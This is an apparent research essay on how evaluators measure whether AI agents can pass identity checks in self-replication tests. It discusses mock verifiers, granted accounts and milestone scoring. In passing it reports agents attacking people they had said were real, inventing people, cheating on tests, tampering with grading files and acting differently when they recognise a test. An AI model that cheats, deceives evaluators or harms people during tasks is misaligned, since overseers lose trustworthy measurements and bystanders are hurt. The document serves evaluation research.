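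The evaluator also cannot count on the agent to be careful around real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a rerun of the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning suggests it thinks it is in a simulation.

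UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that UK AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed its test designs by 1 October, when it announced it could resume most evaluation activity. The incident report also promised extra checks that each task is solvable by the intended route. A hard-failure identity test would not meet that requirement if evaluators applied it strictly. An evaluator who wants to see what the agent does after a refusal, without exposing strangers to it, will have to simulate the other sellers.

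## Replacing the verifier with a mock service

An evaluator who simulates the sellers can simulate the identity check too. The agent fills in a form, uploads a file or sends an API request, and the evaluator's software approves or rejects the application. No bank ends up with a false customer record, and nobody outside the laboratory has to deal with an agent that invents people, as a software maintainer did in the UK AISI incident. The run also continues after an approval, so the evaluator can see whether the agent can pay for a server and start it.

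In exchange, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a pass. Suppose a mock verifier approves the example agent in 60% of the runs that reach it, and the test offers no other route. Then m = 0.6, and the score is

a × m × b = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378

The 0.6 may have nothing to do with the agent's skill. A mock that approves applications whose details are consistent and a mock that approves six in ten at random could both produce the same 0.378.

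### Four kinds of mock

Mock verifiers differ mainly in how much of the application affects the result. The table lists them from least to most realistic.

| Kind of mock | What the agent submits | What decides the result | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub that always approves | Anything, even an empty form | Nothing, because the answer is fixed | The agent reached the check and sent a request |
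| A commercial verifier's test mode | An application in the real service's format | Preset values, such as one particular name | The agent can fill in forms, connect software and find or follow the test instructions |
| Rule-based checker | An applicant's details and documents | Written rules, such as "the two birth dates match" | The agent can meet formal requirements and keep details consistent |
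| Judged checker | The same, perhaps with answers to follow-up questions | A person's or a model's opinion of the application | The agent can convince this particular reviewer |

A stub takes a few lines of code. It sets m to 1 for any agent that submits something, so the example agent scores 0.63, the same as if it had been granted credentials at the check. A stub is therefore a sensible way to test whether the rest of the task works.

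### What a pass in a developer test mode shows

Companies that sell identity checks usually offer a test mode, so that a client's programmers can connect a website to the service without handling real people's documents. An evaluator might well want to use it, because it accepts the same kinds of requests as the live service and returns similar replies.

Vouched's *Test Accounts*, one verifier's public instructions for its test mode, shows that passing has little to do with identity. Each check depends only on the applicant's first and last name. The first name "test" with the last name "pass" succeeds, and any other ordinary name fails. The date of birth, social security number and address must have the right format, but their content doesn't matter. The applicant must upload an identity document and a selfie, but the application passes even if they show different people.

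An agent that has read these instructions will therefore pass every time, while one that enters a full set of plausible details without reading them will always fail with an error about an expired document, whatever date is on the document. So m depends mostly on whether the agent found the instructions or the evaluator put the special name in the prompt. A pass does show that the agent can build a valid request and handle the reply, which are useful skills, but neither requires a real identity.

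Vouched warns against using test mode to measure accuracy on real documents or identities. It also forbids automated testing in test mode, so an evaluation that runs an agent hundreds of times would seem to need special permission.

Other companies' test modes work similarly. At SheerID, which checks whether people are eligible for offers, the outcome of a simulated document review depends on the name of the uploaded file, according to *How to test programs using Test Mode*. Testers at the payment company Worldpay type "magic values" into part of the address, as Worldpay's *Testing* (2025) explains. According to Stripe's *Create a VerificationSession*, test mode does not run the verification checks, though everything else happens as it would live. The tester picks a predefined case. In a live session, a person instead photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and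 Stripe's *Verify your users’ identity documents* lists an error for people whose device has no camera.

Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, has a more complicated test environment. Plaid's *Testing in Sandbox* describes a fictional applicant whose stored details the system compares with the form, field by field. The system treats every uploaded document as genuine and skips the selfie check, but it runs the full risk check. Plaid warns that common testing behaviour, such as repeated attempts from one device with different details, can look risky and cause a failure. If an evaluator runs an agent ten times from the same machine, the earlier runs might therefore cause later ones to fail. The ten results would then not be independent, and m would partly measure the order of the runs.

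### Rules and reviewers

With a rule-based checker, the evaluator writes the conditions for approval, such as a complete form, an adult applicant, a document that is still in date, and the same name on the form and the document. The agent needs an applicant to write about. If the evaluator supplies a file on a fictional person, the test is close to one with granted credentials. If the evaluator supplies nothing, every approval means that the agent invented a person, and the rules measure how consistent the invented details are. Readers can't tell from the pass rate alone which of the two happened.

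Rules also detect only the failures that someone anticipated. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing customer-service work in regulated industries, agents reached the right outcome in 94% of 140 banking runs, but they both reached it and followed the required process in only 6%. In telecommunications, the figures were 67% and 26%. These agents were serving customers rather than applying to become customers, so the percentages don't carry over to identity checks. But a mock that checks only the finished form would also miss process errors, because the form doesn't show whether the agent copied a birth date from the applicant's file or guessed it.

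A judged checker replaces the rules with a reviewer, either a person or a language model, who reads the application and decides whether to believe it. This is closer to services that send doubtful cases to trained staff, and it can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for. However, a reviewer who only reads the application may approve it just because it is well written.

*FINCOSMOS* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop trading strategies for a simulated user, compared graders of this kind. The simulated user was satisfied with 35 of 150 sessions. Adding only the checks that a language model judges would have left 17 accepted, whereas the full set of checks accepted none. In 10 of those 17 sessions, only checks that recomputed the results from the delivered files, instead of reading the report, found a fault. The zero is partly due to two very strict checks that nearly every session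 failed, but even without those, only two sessions would have passed. For an identity check, the equivalent of recomputing is looking the applicant up, so a mock service that relies on a language model's judgment needs a simulated register of people and documents to avoid testing mostly persuasive writing.

Real services also use evidence from outside the application. NIST's guidelines require providers to look for signs of high risk in the applicant's connection, check death records and run automated defences such as bot detection. The guidelines also recommend further checks, such as how long a phone account has existed. A mock service without any of these checks is easier to pass than a real one, and the lack of bot detection is especially relevant because the applicant is an AI agent.

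If the mock replies "date of birth does not match", an agent with several attempts could use the hint. NIST requires providers to stop unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details were correct. But NIST also recommends that providers offer a human referee to people who fail an automated fraud check, so a mock with no appeal may be harsher than a real service on an applicant whose details are genuine.

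### What the RepliBench scores include

The most prominent published scores that cover identity checks come from RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of self-replication tests. Its tasks include passing know-your-customer (KYC) checks for financial services. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded a 60% success rate.

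The institute also published the top score in each of four areas for the third quarter of 2025:

| RepliBench area | Top model score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Obtaining model weights | 80% |
| Staying on a computer after copying | 70% |
| Copying onto a computer | 46% |

According to the institute, models did best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money. An agent would usually face an identity check at those stages, but the 84% doesn't show that models can get through KYC, because the institute gives no separate figure for the KYC task and does not state whether it is among the 11 evaluations in the average. If it is, a model that averaged 60% could have failed the KYC task every time and averaged 66% on the other ten, or passed it every time and averaged 56% on the others.

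A separate KYC score would still need a description of the mock. The AI Security Institute reasonably withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but readers of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* therefore cannot tell whether the KYC task is more like a stub or a sceptical reviewer. The institute describes the tasks as simplified versions of real actions and thinks models are unlikely to succeed at self-replication in real-world conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself.

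These figures are also more than a year old, and newer work on self-replication doesn't fill the gap. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on AI malware that would spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. In simplified tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish. A much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Such malware would take over other people's devices instead of renting a server, which is a criminal way to avoid a cloud provider's identity check, so the results add no evidence on KYC. No public result seems to give a success rate for an identity check on its own.

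### Too easy or too hard

A mock can be wrong in either direction, and the size of the error depends on the threat model. For an honest agent working alone, with an identity check on every route, the whole 0.378 is error, which is the failure of outcome validity described earlier. A stricter mock would reduce this error but not eliminate it.

If the threat model includes a willing person who applies with genuine documents, the comparison changes, because real services reject many genuine people. The US General Services Administration (GSA) tested how often five systems wrongly rejected volunteers who photographed their identity documents and themselves at home. SAIC (2026), a US government contractor, reports that the median system in the GSA study accepted 85% of genuine users. It also cites Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests of 3,024 combinations of document, face and anti-spoofing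 software, in which the median combination accepted only 46%.

The example agent and its helper would succeed in about 54% of runs if they had an 85% chance of passing the check, and in about 29% if they had a 46% chance. With a stub, the measured success rate would be 63%. With a mock that approved only 30% of genuine applications, perhaps because of a badly written rule, it would be 19%. The same evaluator could therefore overstate or understate the risk, depending on the mock.

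A broken mock can be hard to notice because the failures it causes look like ordinary agent failures. For example, the upload button might not respond to an automated browser, or a rule might reject every surname with an accent. An agent that fails ten times because of such a bug gets the same score as an agent that cannot fill in forms. Two simple checks help catch these bugs. A person with the same materials as the agent should be able to pass, and an application with an obvious contradiction should be rejected. If either result is wrong, the evaluator needs to fix the mock before measuring anything.

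Agents can also pass by tampering with the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found cheating by all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. If the mock runs on the same machine as the agent, the agent might find and edit the file that records approvals. That would be alarming, but it would not be evidence about the agent's ability to pass identity checks. The mock should run somewhere the agent can't reach, and the evaluator should read the logs of successful runs as well as failed ones.

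### Agents that recognise the test

An agent can often tell that a verifier is not real. Vouched's test keys begin with the word "test". Stripe's sample reply contains a field called "livemode", set to false. Plaid's fictional applicant is Leslie Knope of Pawnee, Indiana, the main character of an American television comedy, who will have appeared in any large language model's training data. A mock that the evaluator builds from scratch may be less obvious, but a bank with no history, no other customers and an address on a private network would still look unusual.

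Recognizing the mock service could raise or lower m. An agent that thinks the service is fake may enter invented details that it would never give a real bank. An agent that suspects somebody is measuring its dangerous abilities may hold back. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) lists both possibilities, along with cheating that exploits the knowledge that a task is a test.

They also measured how well models recognise tests. Twelve models read transcripts from a collection of 746, some from evaluations and some from real use, and answered up to five questions about where each one came from. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-model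 families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

These numbers measure how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on recognition, since a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test. Their real-use transcripts also came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. But their result is consistent with *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which found that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7.

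It is much less clear whether models act on what they recognise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies on this. In one, reasoning models sometimes wrote that they were being tested, with little effect on their behaviour. In the other, recognising a test and acting on it varied independently. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its own tests. It found no model reasoning openly about deliberately underperforming, though in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. The search covered older models and could detect only what they wrote down.

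The most useful experiment with a mock verifier is probably to remove the obvious clues and run the test, then run it again after telling the agent that the verifier is simulated. If m rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the example agent's score goes from 0.378 to 0.567 with no change in its ability, and the evaluator has learned that the agent behaves differently when it thinks nobody real is involved. If m doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may not care whether the bank is real, or it may have recognised the mock both times. Measuring how recognisable the test is can help the evaluator distinguish between these explanations. Li and colleagues released their method as open software that works with any test written for Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework.

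### Calibrating a mock against a real service

An evaluator can make m more meaningful by adjusting the mock until it makes the same mistakes as a real service, at about the same rates. The two rates that matter are the false acceptance rate, F, which is the share of false applications that a service approves, and the false rejection rate, R, which is the share of genuine applications that it turns away.

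DHS has already run comparisons of this kind on commercial products. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes a test of 12 systems for checking identity documents. Testers used 1,000 real state-issued cards and 1,000 fakes, photographed them with several kinds of smartphone, and recorded both error rates for each system. For a mock, the procedure would be:

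1. Assemble a set of genuine documents from volunteers who have agreed to take part, and a set of known fakes held by the service or a public agency.
2. With the service's consent, run both sets through its checks and record every decision.
3. Run the same sets through the mock and compare F and R.
4. Adjust the mock, then repeat the comparison on documents that played no part in the adjustment.

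Suppose the real service accepts 50 of the 1,000 fakes, so F = 0.05, while the mock accepts 600 (invented figures). If the example agent submitted only false applications of about the same quality as the fakes, its estimate would fall from 0.378 to 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.0315. The mock would have overstated the agent's chances twelvefold. The 95% margin of error on the 5% is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 fakes, but more than 4 points with 100, which is nearly as large as the rate itself.

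When agents submit a mixture of genuine and false applications, the pass rate combines both error rates. If q is the share that are genuine, then

m = q × (1 − R) + (1 − q) × F

With q = 0.5, R = 0.15 and F = 0.05, the service accepts 85% of genuine applications and 5% of false ones, so m is 0.45. This average is far from both rates. An evaluator should report them separately, because the first matters for an agent with a human helper and the second for an agent that lies.

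The evaluator needs to compare the decisions of the mock and the real service on each document, because matching both rates isn't quite enough. The two might each accept 50 fakes but not the same 50, and an agent good at producing the kind the mock accepts would score well on the mock and fail at the service. The fakes also have to resemble what agents submit. NIST notes that how well fraud checks work depends on the applicant population, perhaps more than on anything else, and AI agents are a very unusual population.

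Choosing which service to copy is also difficult. In a 2025 DHS test of seven document checkers, one met the target for false acceptances and a different one met the target for false rejections, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that five of 16 systems that compare a selfie with a document met all the department's goals in a test with 1,632 volunteers. A mock could be quite lenient or strict and still match some product on the market, so it is better to name the service that the mock imitates or to give a range. If F lay anywhere between 1% and 20%, the example agent's score with false applications would run from 0.006 to 0.126.

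A document-only mock also leaves out the selfie comparison, which required living volunteers with phones to test. The evaluator could omit the face check and report m as the pass rate for documents alone, or add a person to both the test and the threat model.

Some of the necessary data may already exist. NIST requires identity-checking services to monitor how well their fraud checks perform and recommends regular independent testing, so a cooperative provider could share its error rates without giving an agent access to its live system. The evaluator would need to request new rates periodically, because providers update their checks and an older mock may become too lenient. The detailed results should stay private because criminals could use a list of the fakes that a real service accepted.

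## Giving the agent a verified account or test identity

If an evaluator lends the agent an identity, someone else has already passed the check, so the agent can continue with the task and the evaluator doesn't have to decide how strict a mock verifier should be. METR did this in one of the earliest tests of this kind, and benchmarks of AI earning power assume that an account exists. However, lending an identity usually removes more of the task than the identity check.

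### Three kinds of grant

The most complete grant is an account that the evaluator has verified in advance. The evaluator opens an account with a cloud provider in the name of the evaluator's organisation, passes the identity check, adds a payment method and gives the agent the login. The agent then doesn't have to compare providers, find out that the provider checks identities or risk being refused an account. If only the later steps remain, the example agent scores 0.7 instead of 0.63.

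A synthetic identity is a fictional person or company that only the test environment accepts, like the sitcom character in Plaid's sandbox. A mock verifier still decides whether the applicant passes, but it only has to recognise an applicant the evaluator invented, so the evaluator doesn't need to calibrate it against a real service. If the agent always enters the details correctly, it scores 0.63.

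The identity has to stay inside the test, or a real company may end up with a false customer record. ARC Evals (now METR) once gave an agent a login for TaskRabbit, a real marketplace for odd jobs, along with a made-up name, a phone number, an email address and a debit card.

The third kind of grant is a person who completes the check when the agent asks. The agent has to find a provider, realise that it can't truthfully go further alone, stop and explain what it needs. Suppose it stops and explains this in 80% of the runs that reach the check, and the person always passes. The score is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. In the other 20%, the agent may have given up or invented a customer, and the evaluator should report those cases separately.

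| Does the agent still have to... | Account verified in advance | Synthetic identity | Person on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose a provider? | No | Yes, among simulated ones | Yes |
| notice the identity check? | No | Yes, though the supplied details are a hint | Yes |
| fill in the application? | No | Yes | Partly |
| ask for help? | No | No | Yes |
| recover from a refusal? | No | Only if the mock can refuse | Only if the person or provider can refuse |
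| pay for the server and run it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The person who completes identity checks at the agent's request needs a script. Without one, the helper might recommend a cheaper machine or mention that another provider is quicker, and the score would then partly reflect the helper's knowledge. Kinniment and colleagues wrote instructions for overseers who had to play the people an agent contacted. An identity test could use the same method, with a rule that the helper completes the check and gives no advice.

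### METR's 2023 pilot

Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude. Each agent attempted the same 12 tasks once, and a person graded each of the 48 runs as complete, partially complete or not complete. The easiest task was to find a password in a set of files. The hardest tasks included a simulated phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part.

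The agents often failed to create accounts with services such as email providers. The researchers left account creation in some tasks but supplied credentials for most. For a task that involved a phone call, they gave the agent an account with Twilio, which lets programs place calls. For two tasks that involved running language models on rented machines, they gave it an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider.

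They did this because they wanted "diverse indicators of agent ability". If most of the tasks had begun with opening an account, most of the scores would have measured that one ability, staying at zero until an agent learned to open accounts and then jumping together. The argument is even stronger for a legal identity check, which no honest agent can learn to pass alone.

The agents completed nine of the 48 runs and partially completed three. All four found the password. Two made the phone call, and the other two failed even though they had a working Twilio account. One stopped looking for the credentials after a single guess, and the other wrongly concluded that they were invalid. Setting g to 1 for granted credentials is an idealisation, because the agent still has to find the login, remember it and use it correctly. An evaluator can check this by counting the runs with a successful login.

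One of the AWS tasks closely resembled the second half of the server-rental task. The agent had to configure a machine, install an open-source language model called GPT-J and confirm that it could generate text. None of the four agents managed it. The best attempt earned a partial grade for setting up a large machine and copying the relevant code onto it. All four also failed the other AWS task, which was to retrain a model to handle longer texts. So the identity check wasn't the main obstacle to these agents getting a working server in 2023. Hard-failure scoring would have recorded the same eight failures without showing that the agents also couldn't do the rest.

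The grant in the phishing task didn't cover everything the agent needed. It included an email account and a debit card, but no account with a web host. In the run that Kinniment and colleagues describe in detail, the agent ignored the email address they had supplied and tried to sign up with two hosting companies using a placeholder address. A "security check" deterred it at the first company, and at the second it got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page. The security check may have been a bot-detection puzzle rather than a request for identification, so the run is weak evidence about identity checks. It still shows that an agent free to choose its own route will run into services the evaluator hadn't planned for. The evaluator needs to decide beforehand whether to extend the grant, simulate the new service or let the run fail.

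### Earnings without an account

Benchmarks of agents' earning power tend not to use accounts. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer has over 1,400 real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), inspired by SWE-Lancer, attaches prices to more than 1,100 programming tasks and scores the answers automatically. It puts the tasks' total value at about $1.6 million, which looks doubtful, since 1,100 tasks at its average price of about $306 would be worth roughly $340,000. Both benchmarks count a solved task as money earned, although no agent opens an account, wins a job or receives a payment.

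The assumption is easiest to see in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations and data analyses. The agent receives a written brief and the client's files. Human evaluators then compare its work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. If so, the agent's "dollars earned" score rises by what the professional's version cost. An agent that completed every project would score $143,991.

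Most of the projects came from freelancers with verified Upwork accounts, who had on average completed 89 jobs and earned $23,364 on the site. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent could build a reputation or pass an identity check. A new account with no reviews would probably not win the same projects at the same prices, even if a real person had verified it. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that required human interaction. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, gives customer service and tutoring as examples.

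These omissions mattered little while agents were bad at the work. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard, so even a perfect account would have brought in very little money. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, compared with about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For an agent that completes 41.3% of projects, the lack of an account could be one of the main things keeping it from an income.

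The average project price was $632.60. If an agent's chance of success doesn't depend on the price, Fable 5 would earn roughly $100 per attempt at its 15.8% success rate, and Fable 5.2 would earn about $261 at its 41.3% rate. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. Qu and colleagues' condition for a self-funding agent is that expected revenue at least covers costs. With the same spending limit, Fable 5.2 would meet that condition, but Fable 5 would not if it spent the full amount.

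This is generous to the agent. Freelance sites take a commission, and a freelancer who has more than half of their work rejected will soon have terrible reviews. The benchmark also supplied a computer with over 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor, all of which a self-funding agent would have to pay for.

The earnings also depend on whether a person or an automated judge decides that a client would have paid. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%. Evaluators who want to know whether an agent could support itself should therefore be wary of automatically scored earnings for this kind of work, aside from the separate problem of the missing account.

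In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks for Epoch AI. They expect progress on all three to track real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't imply that AI can automate whole digital professions. A freelancer's work also includes getting paid, which usually requires a verified account.

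### Real accounts that people set up

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents, each with its own computer, pursue goals together on the live internet. AI Digest, which runs it, gives every new agent a GitHub account and a Google Workspace account for email and documents. Many websites accept Google sign-in, which some of the agents used to join Substack, Twitter and Printful, a service for selling printed merchandise (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*).

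One grant can therefore lead to several more accounts. The agents signed up for these services themselves, but they relied on accounts that people had set up for them. An evaluator who scores agents by the accounts they open should report which of those depended on a granted account, so that the agent doesn't get credit for some of the evaluator's work.

Agents can also lose track of accounts, as they did in METR's pilot. According to Binksmith, an agent in the Village sometimes forgets it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. The agents have to condense their notes when their memory gets too long, and a login is easy to leave out. An hour-long test would probably miss this problem, which would matter a lot for an agent that had to manage its accounts for months.

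AI Digest's *Village blog* lists the successes of the Village's agents as $2,000 that four of them raised for charity, a competition to sell merchandise and an event that brought 23 people together in a park. But until August 2025, anyone watching could write to the agents in their group chat. Binksmith recalls that viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. The $2,000 came from this period, so it reflects the agents, the accounts and an unknown amount of help from strangers. The organisers later closed the chat to viewers to see what the agents did by themselves.

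Kozobarich (2026) reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the Village had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day by 2026. She calls it closer to a field site than a controlled experiment, which seems right, because nobody has run the same goal many times with and without the granted accounts. The Village therefore provides no success rate to compare with the example agent's 0.63. It is more useful for studying what agents do with an account over weeks or months.

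A real account also lets an agent contact real people. The Village's agents must ask for approval before they contact someone or post on a website meant for humans, but they may reply freely to people who write to them first. AI Digest introduced this rule because the agents often overestimated how much their messages would help the recipients, or didn't consider whether they would help. A laboratory that grants real accounts would need a similar rule, especially after the UK AISI incident.

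### When the threat model includes a human enabler

The score of 0.63 is for the example agent together with a human enabler, someone who lends it an account and doesn't take it back. It is the right score only if the threat model includes such a person.

In ordinary commercial use, people often give agents access to accounts or credentials. *SoK* defines an autonomous financial agent as one that holds assets and payment instruments, such as accounts or delegated payment credentials, and makes transactions without human approval for each one. Such an agent has normally been given its access before it does anything wrong. If the worry is that it will misuse that access, a test with granted credentials is realistic, provided the grant resembles the one in deployment. For example, an agent that normally works with a $200 spending limit shouldn't have an unlimited card in the test.

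The account's owner can also intervene. If the owner notices something odd and closes the account in 30% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, the success rate falls from 0.63 to 0.441. An evaluator who never takes the account back won't measure this drop.

A criminal who deliberately uses an agent is a more committed enabler. Kinniment and colleagues considered both this case and that of a badly misaligned system acting by itself. The criminal wants the agent to succeed and has no reason to close the account, so 0.63 is a reasonable estimate if the provider accepts the application. If the criminal also chooses the provider and places the order, 0.7 is closer. Leaving the human out of this test would understate the risk, because the user may be able to pass an identity check that stops the agent.

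Scoring is harder when the agent starts alone and has to recruit a helper. RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, already lets AI agents hire humans for physical work. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing, which suggests that willing workers may be easier to find than agents that pay. Under this threat model, finding the helper is part of the agent's task, so an evaluator who supplies one skips a step. If the agent found a willing and eligible person in only 10% of the runs that reached the check, and had no other route, its success rate would be 0.063 instead of 0.63. To measure how often the agent finds such a person, an evaluator would have to use actors or simulated people, for the same reasons that rule out testing on an unsuspecting bank.

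If nobody helps the agent, a test that grants it an account measures the wrong thing, because the agent's real success rate is 0.63 × r. An evaluator can give such an agent money or computing power without lending it an identity. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published an email whose sender described itself as an AI agent working under roughly these conditions. It said it had a server, a limited budget for model use and a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, which it had 24 hours to turn into $10. It was not allowed to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity verification or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. An email is weak evidence of what an agent can do, but those rules would work well in a proper test. An agent that reached $10 under them would have shown that it could earn a little money honestly without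 a borrowed identity, but only with a server that someone else paid for.

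## Scoring the other steps conditionally on the check

Starting an agent with a verified account is one use of a more general technique, in which the evaluator sets up the state just after a difficult step and lets the agent continue from there. Repeating this at several points gives a separate success rate for each part of the task. The evaluator can then report how well the agent does before and after the identity check, and list its chance of passing the check as unknown.

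### The milestone method

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe how the technique works. The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent has to reach in a fixed order. For each one, the evaluator starts the agent as if it had already reached the milestone before, runs it many times and records how often it gets to the next. Multiplying the rates gives an estimate for the whole task:

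success rate = P(first milestone) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the second) × ...

The starting state can come from a human-written solution or from one of the agent's own successful runs. Phuong and colleagues had proposed the method earlier in 2024 for tasks that agents rarely complete.

The later steps of the server-rental task could have three milestones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent pays successfully in 95% of runs, starts the machine in 92% of those, and gets it to answer requests in 80% of the runs that remain. The product is about 0.70, which is the example agent's b. The evaluator can also see from the breakdown that the last step causes most of the failures.

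The method saves the most effort on hard tasks. Suppose an agent completes each half of a task 5% of the time, so it completes the whole task once in 400 runs. If the evaluator runs the whole task 100 times, about 95 runs end in the first half, and there is a 78% chance that none reaches the goal. If the evaluator instead runs each half 100 times, the standard error of the estimated success rate falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points for similar effort, because each run is shorter. The example agent succeeds too often to benefit much. Running each part ten times instead of the complete task ten times reduces the standard error of its estimated success rate only from 0.153 to 0.147. The main reason to use milestones here is therefore to get past the identity check.

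*StatePortal* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test that starts at the beginning of a task can hide about an agent's ability at later steps. It covers 61 software tasks where the behaviour of interest appears only after a long series of actions, for example deep into a game. An agent finished none of its 549 trials when it started from the opening screen, but 10.4% when it started from a saved state just before the action under test.

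Even the 10.4% understates how often the agent could finish from a correct starting point. An AI system had written the saved states, and they restored the right situation in only 36.6% of trials. The agent finished about 28% of those trials. An evaluator therefore has to confirm that a prepared state works before counting a run from it as a failure. In the server task, that could mean logging in to the account and checking that it can place an order.

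### A range for an unknown check

The milestone method needs a success rate for every step, and the evaluator often has none for the identity check. The evaluator can report g = 0 for an honest agent working alone. But if the threat model allows the agent to lie or recruit a person, g is unknown. The evaluator can't lawfully test the agent's lies on an unsuspecting bank, and the agent's success in recruiting depends on people outside the test.

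The formula for the whole task still works if the evaluator leaves g open:

end-to-end success = a × [g + (1 − g) × r] × b

The bracketed term equals r when g = 0 and 1 when g = 1, so the result lies between a × r × b and a × b. For the example agent, the range is 0 to 0.63 if no seller skips the check (r = 0), and 0.315 to 0.63 if a refused agent finds another route half the time (r = 0.5).

Economists call this partial identification. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) describes it as a way to combine data with credible assumptions and report a bound when these don't determine a single number. He criticises "incredible certitude", the habit of giving exact figures based on unsupported assumptions.

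Setting g to 0 or 1 without saying so can mislead readers. If one laboratory reports 0 under hard failure and another reports 0.63 with a granted account, readers might think the laboratories tested different agents, when they only made opposite assumptions about g. If r is 0.5, the reported 0 is also outside the range.

Evaluators can narrow the range by adding assumptions, as long as they state them:

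| Assumption about g | Range if r = 0 | Range if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.63 | 0.315 to 0.63 |
| At most 0.05 | 0 to 0.03 | 0.315 to 0.33 |
| Exactly 0, an honest agent alone | 0 | 0.315 |
| Exactly 1, somebody lends an account | 0.63 | 0.63 |

An upper limit of 0.05 might come from a mock verifier that the evaluator has calibrated against a real service. This limit narrows the range a great deal, so it needs good evidence. An evaluator who knows nothing about r has to use 0 as the lower end, even if g is certainly 0, and the range is again 0 to 0.63.

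More runs don't narrow the range, just as they don't close the gaps between the four scores. Manski separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain at any sample size. Both affect the range. With only ten runs of each part, the true upper end could be as high as 0.9.

The range is narrow when an agent rarely completes the later steps. If the example agent completed them only 2% of the time, the range would run from 0 to 0.018, and the evaluator would have a useful upper limit without knowing anything about the check. This may have been true of the agents in METR's 2023 pilot, which failed to get a language model running even with a working cloud account. As agents get better at the later steps, the upper end rises and the unknown chance of passing the check matters more.

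### When the product is too low

The upper end of the range is a real limit only if the milestones cover every way of finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They gave agents ten short tasks, such as debugging a program or analysing a spreadsheet, and compared two estimates of the success rate. One came from 100 complete runs of each task. The other came from 100 runs at each milestone, with later milestones starting from randomly chosen successful runs of the previous one. The agents used GPT-4o or, on easier tasks, GPT-3.5.

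They graded the complete runs in two ways. The first counted a run as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in the right order. With this grading, the true success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. The second considered only the final answer. With this grading, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone method underestimated it on all seven.

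Some milestone estimates were far too low. On a task about quantities of freon gas, the estimate was 56%, but the agent succeeded in 91% of runs. On a puzzle hunt through a set of folders, the figures were 39% and 79%. Averaged over the ten tasks, the estimate was 44% and the true rate was 58%.

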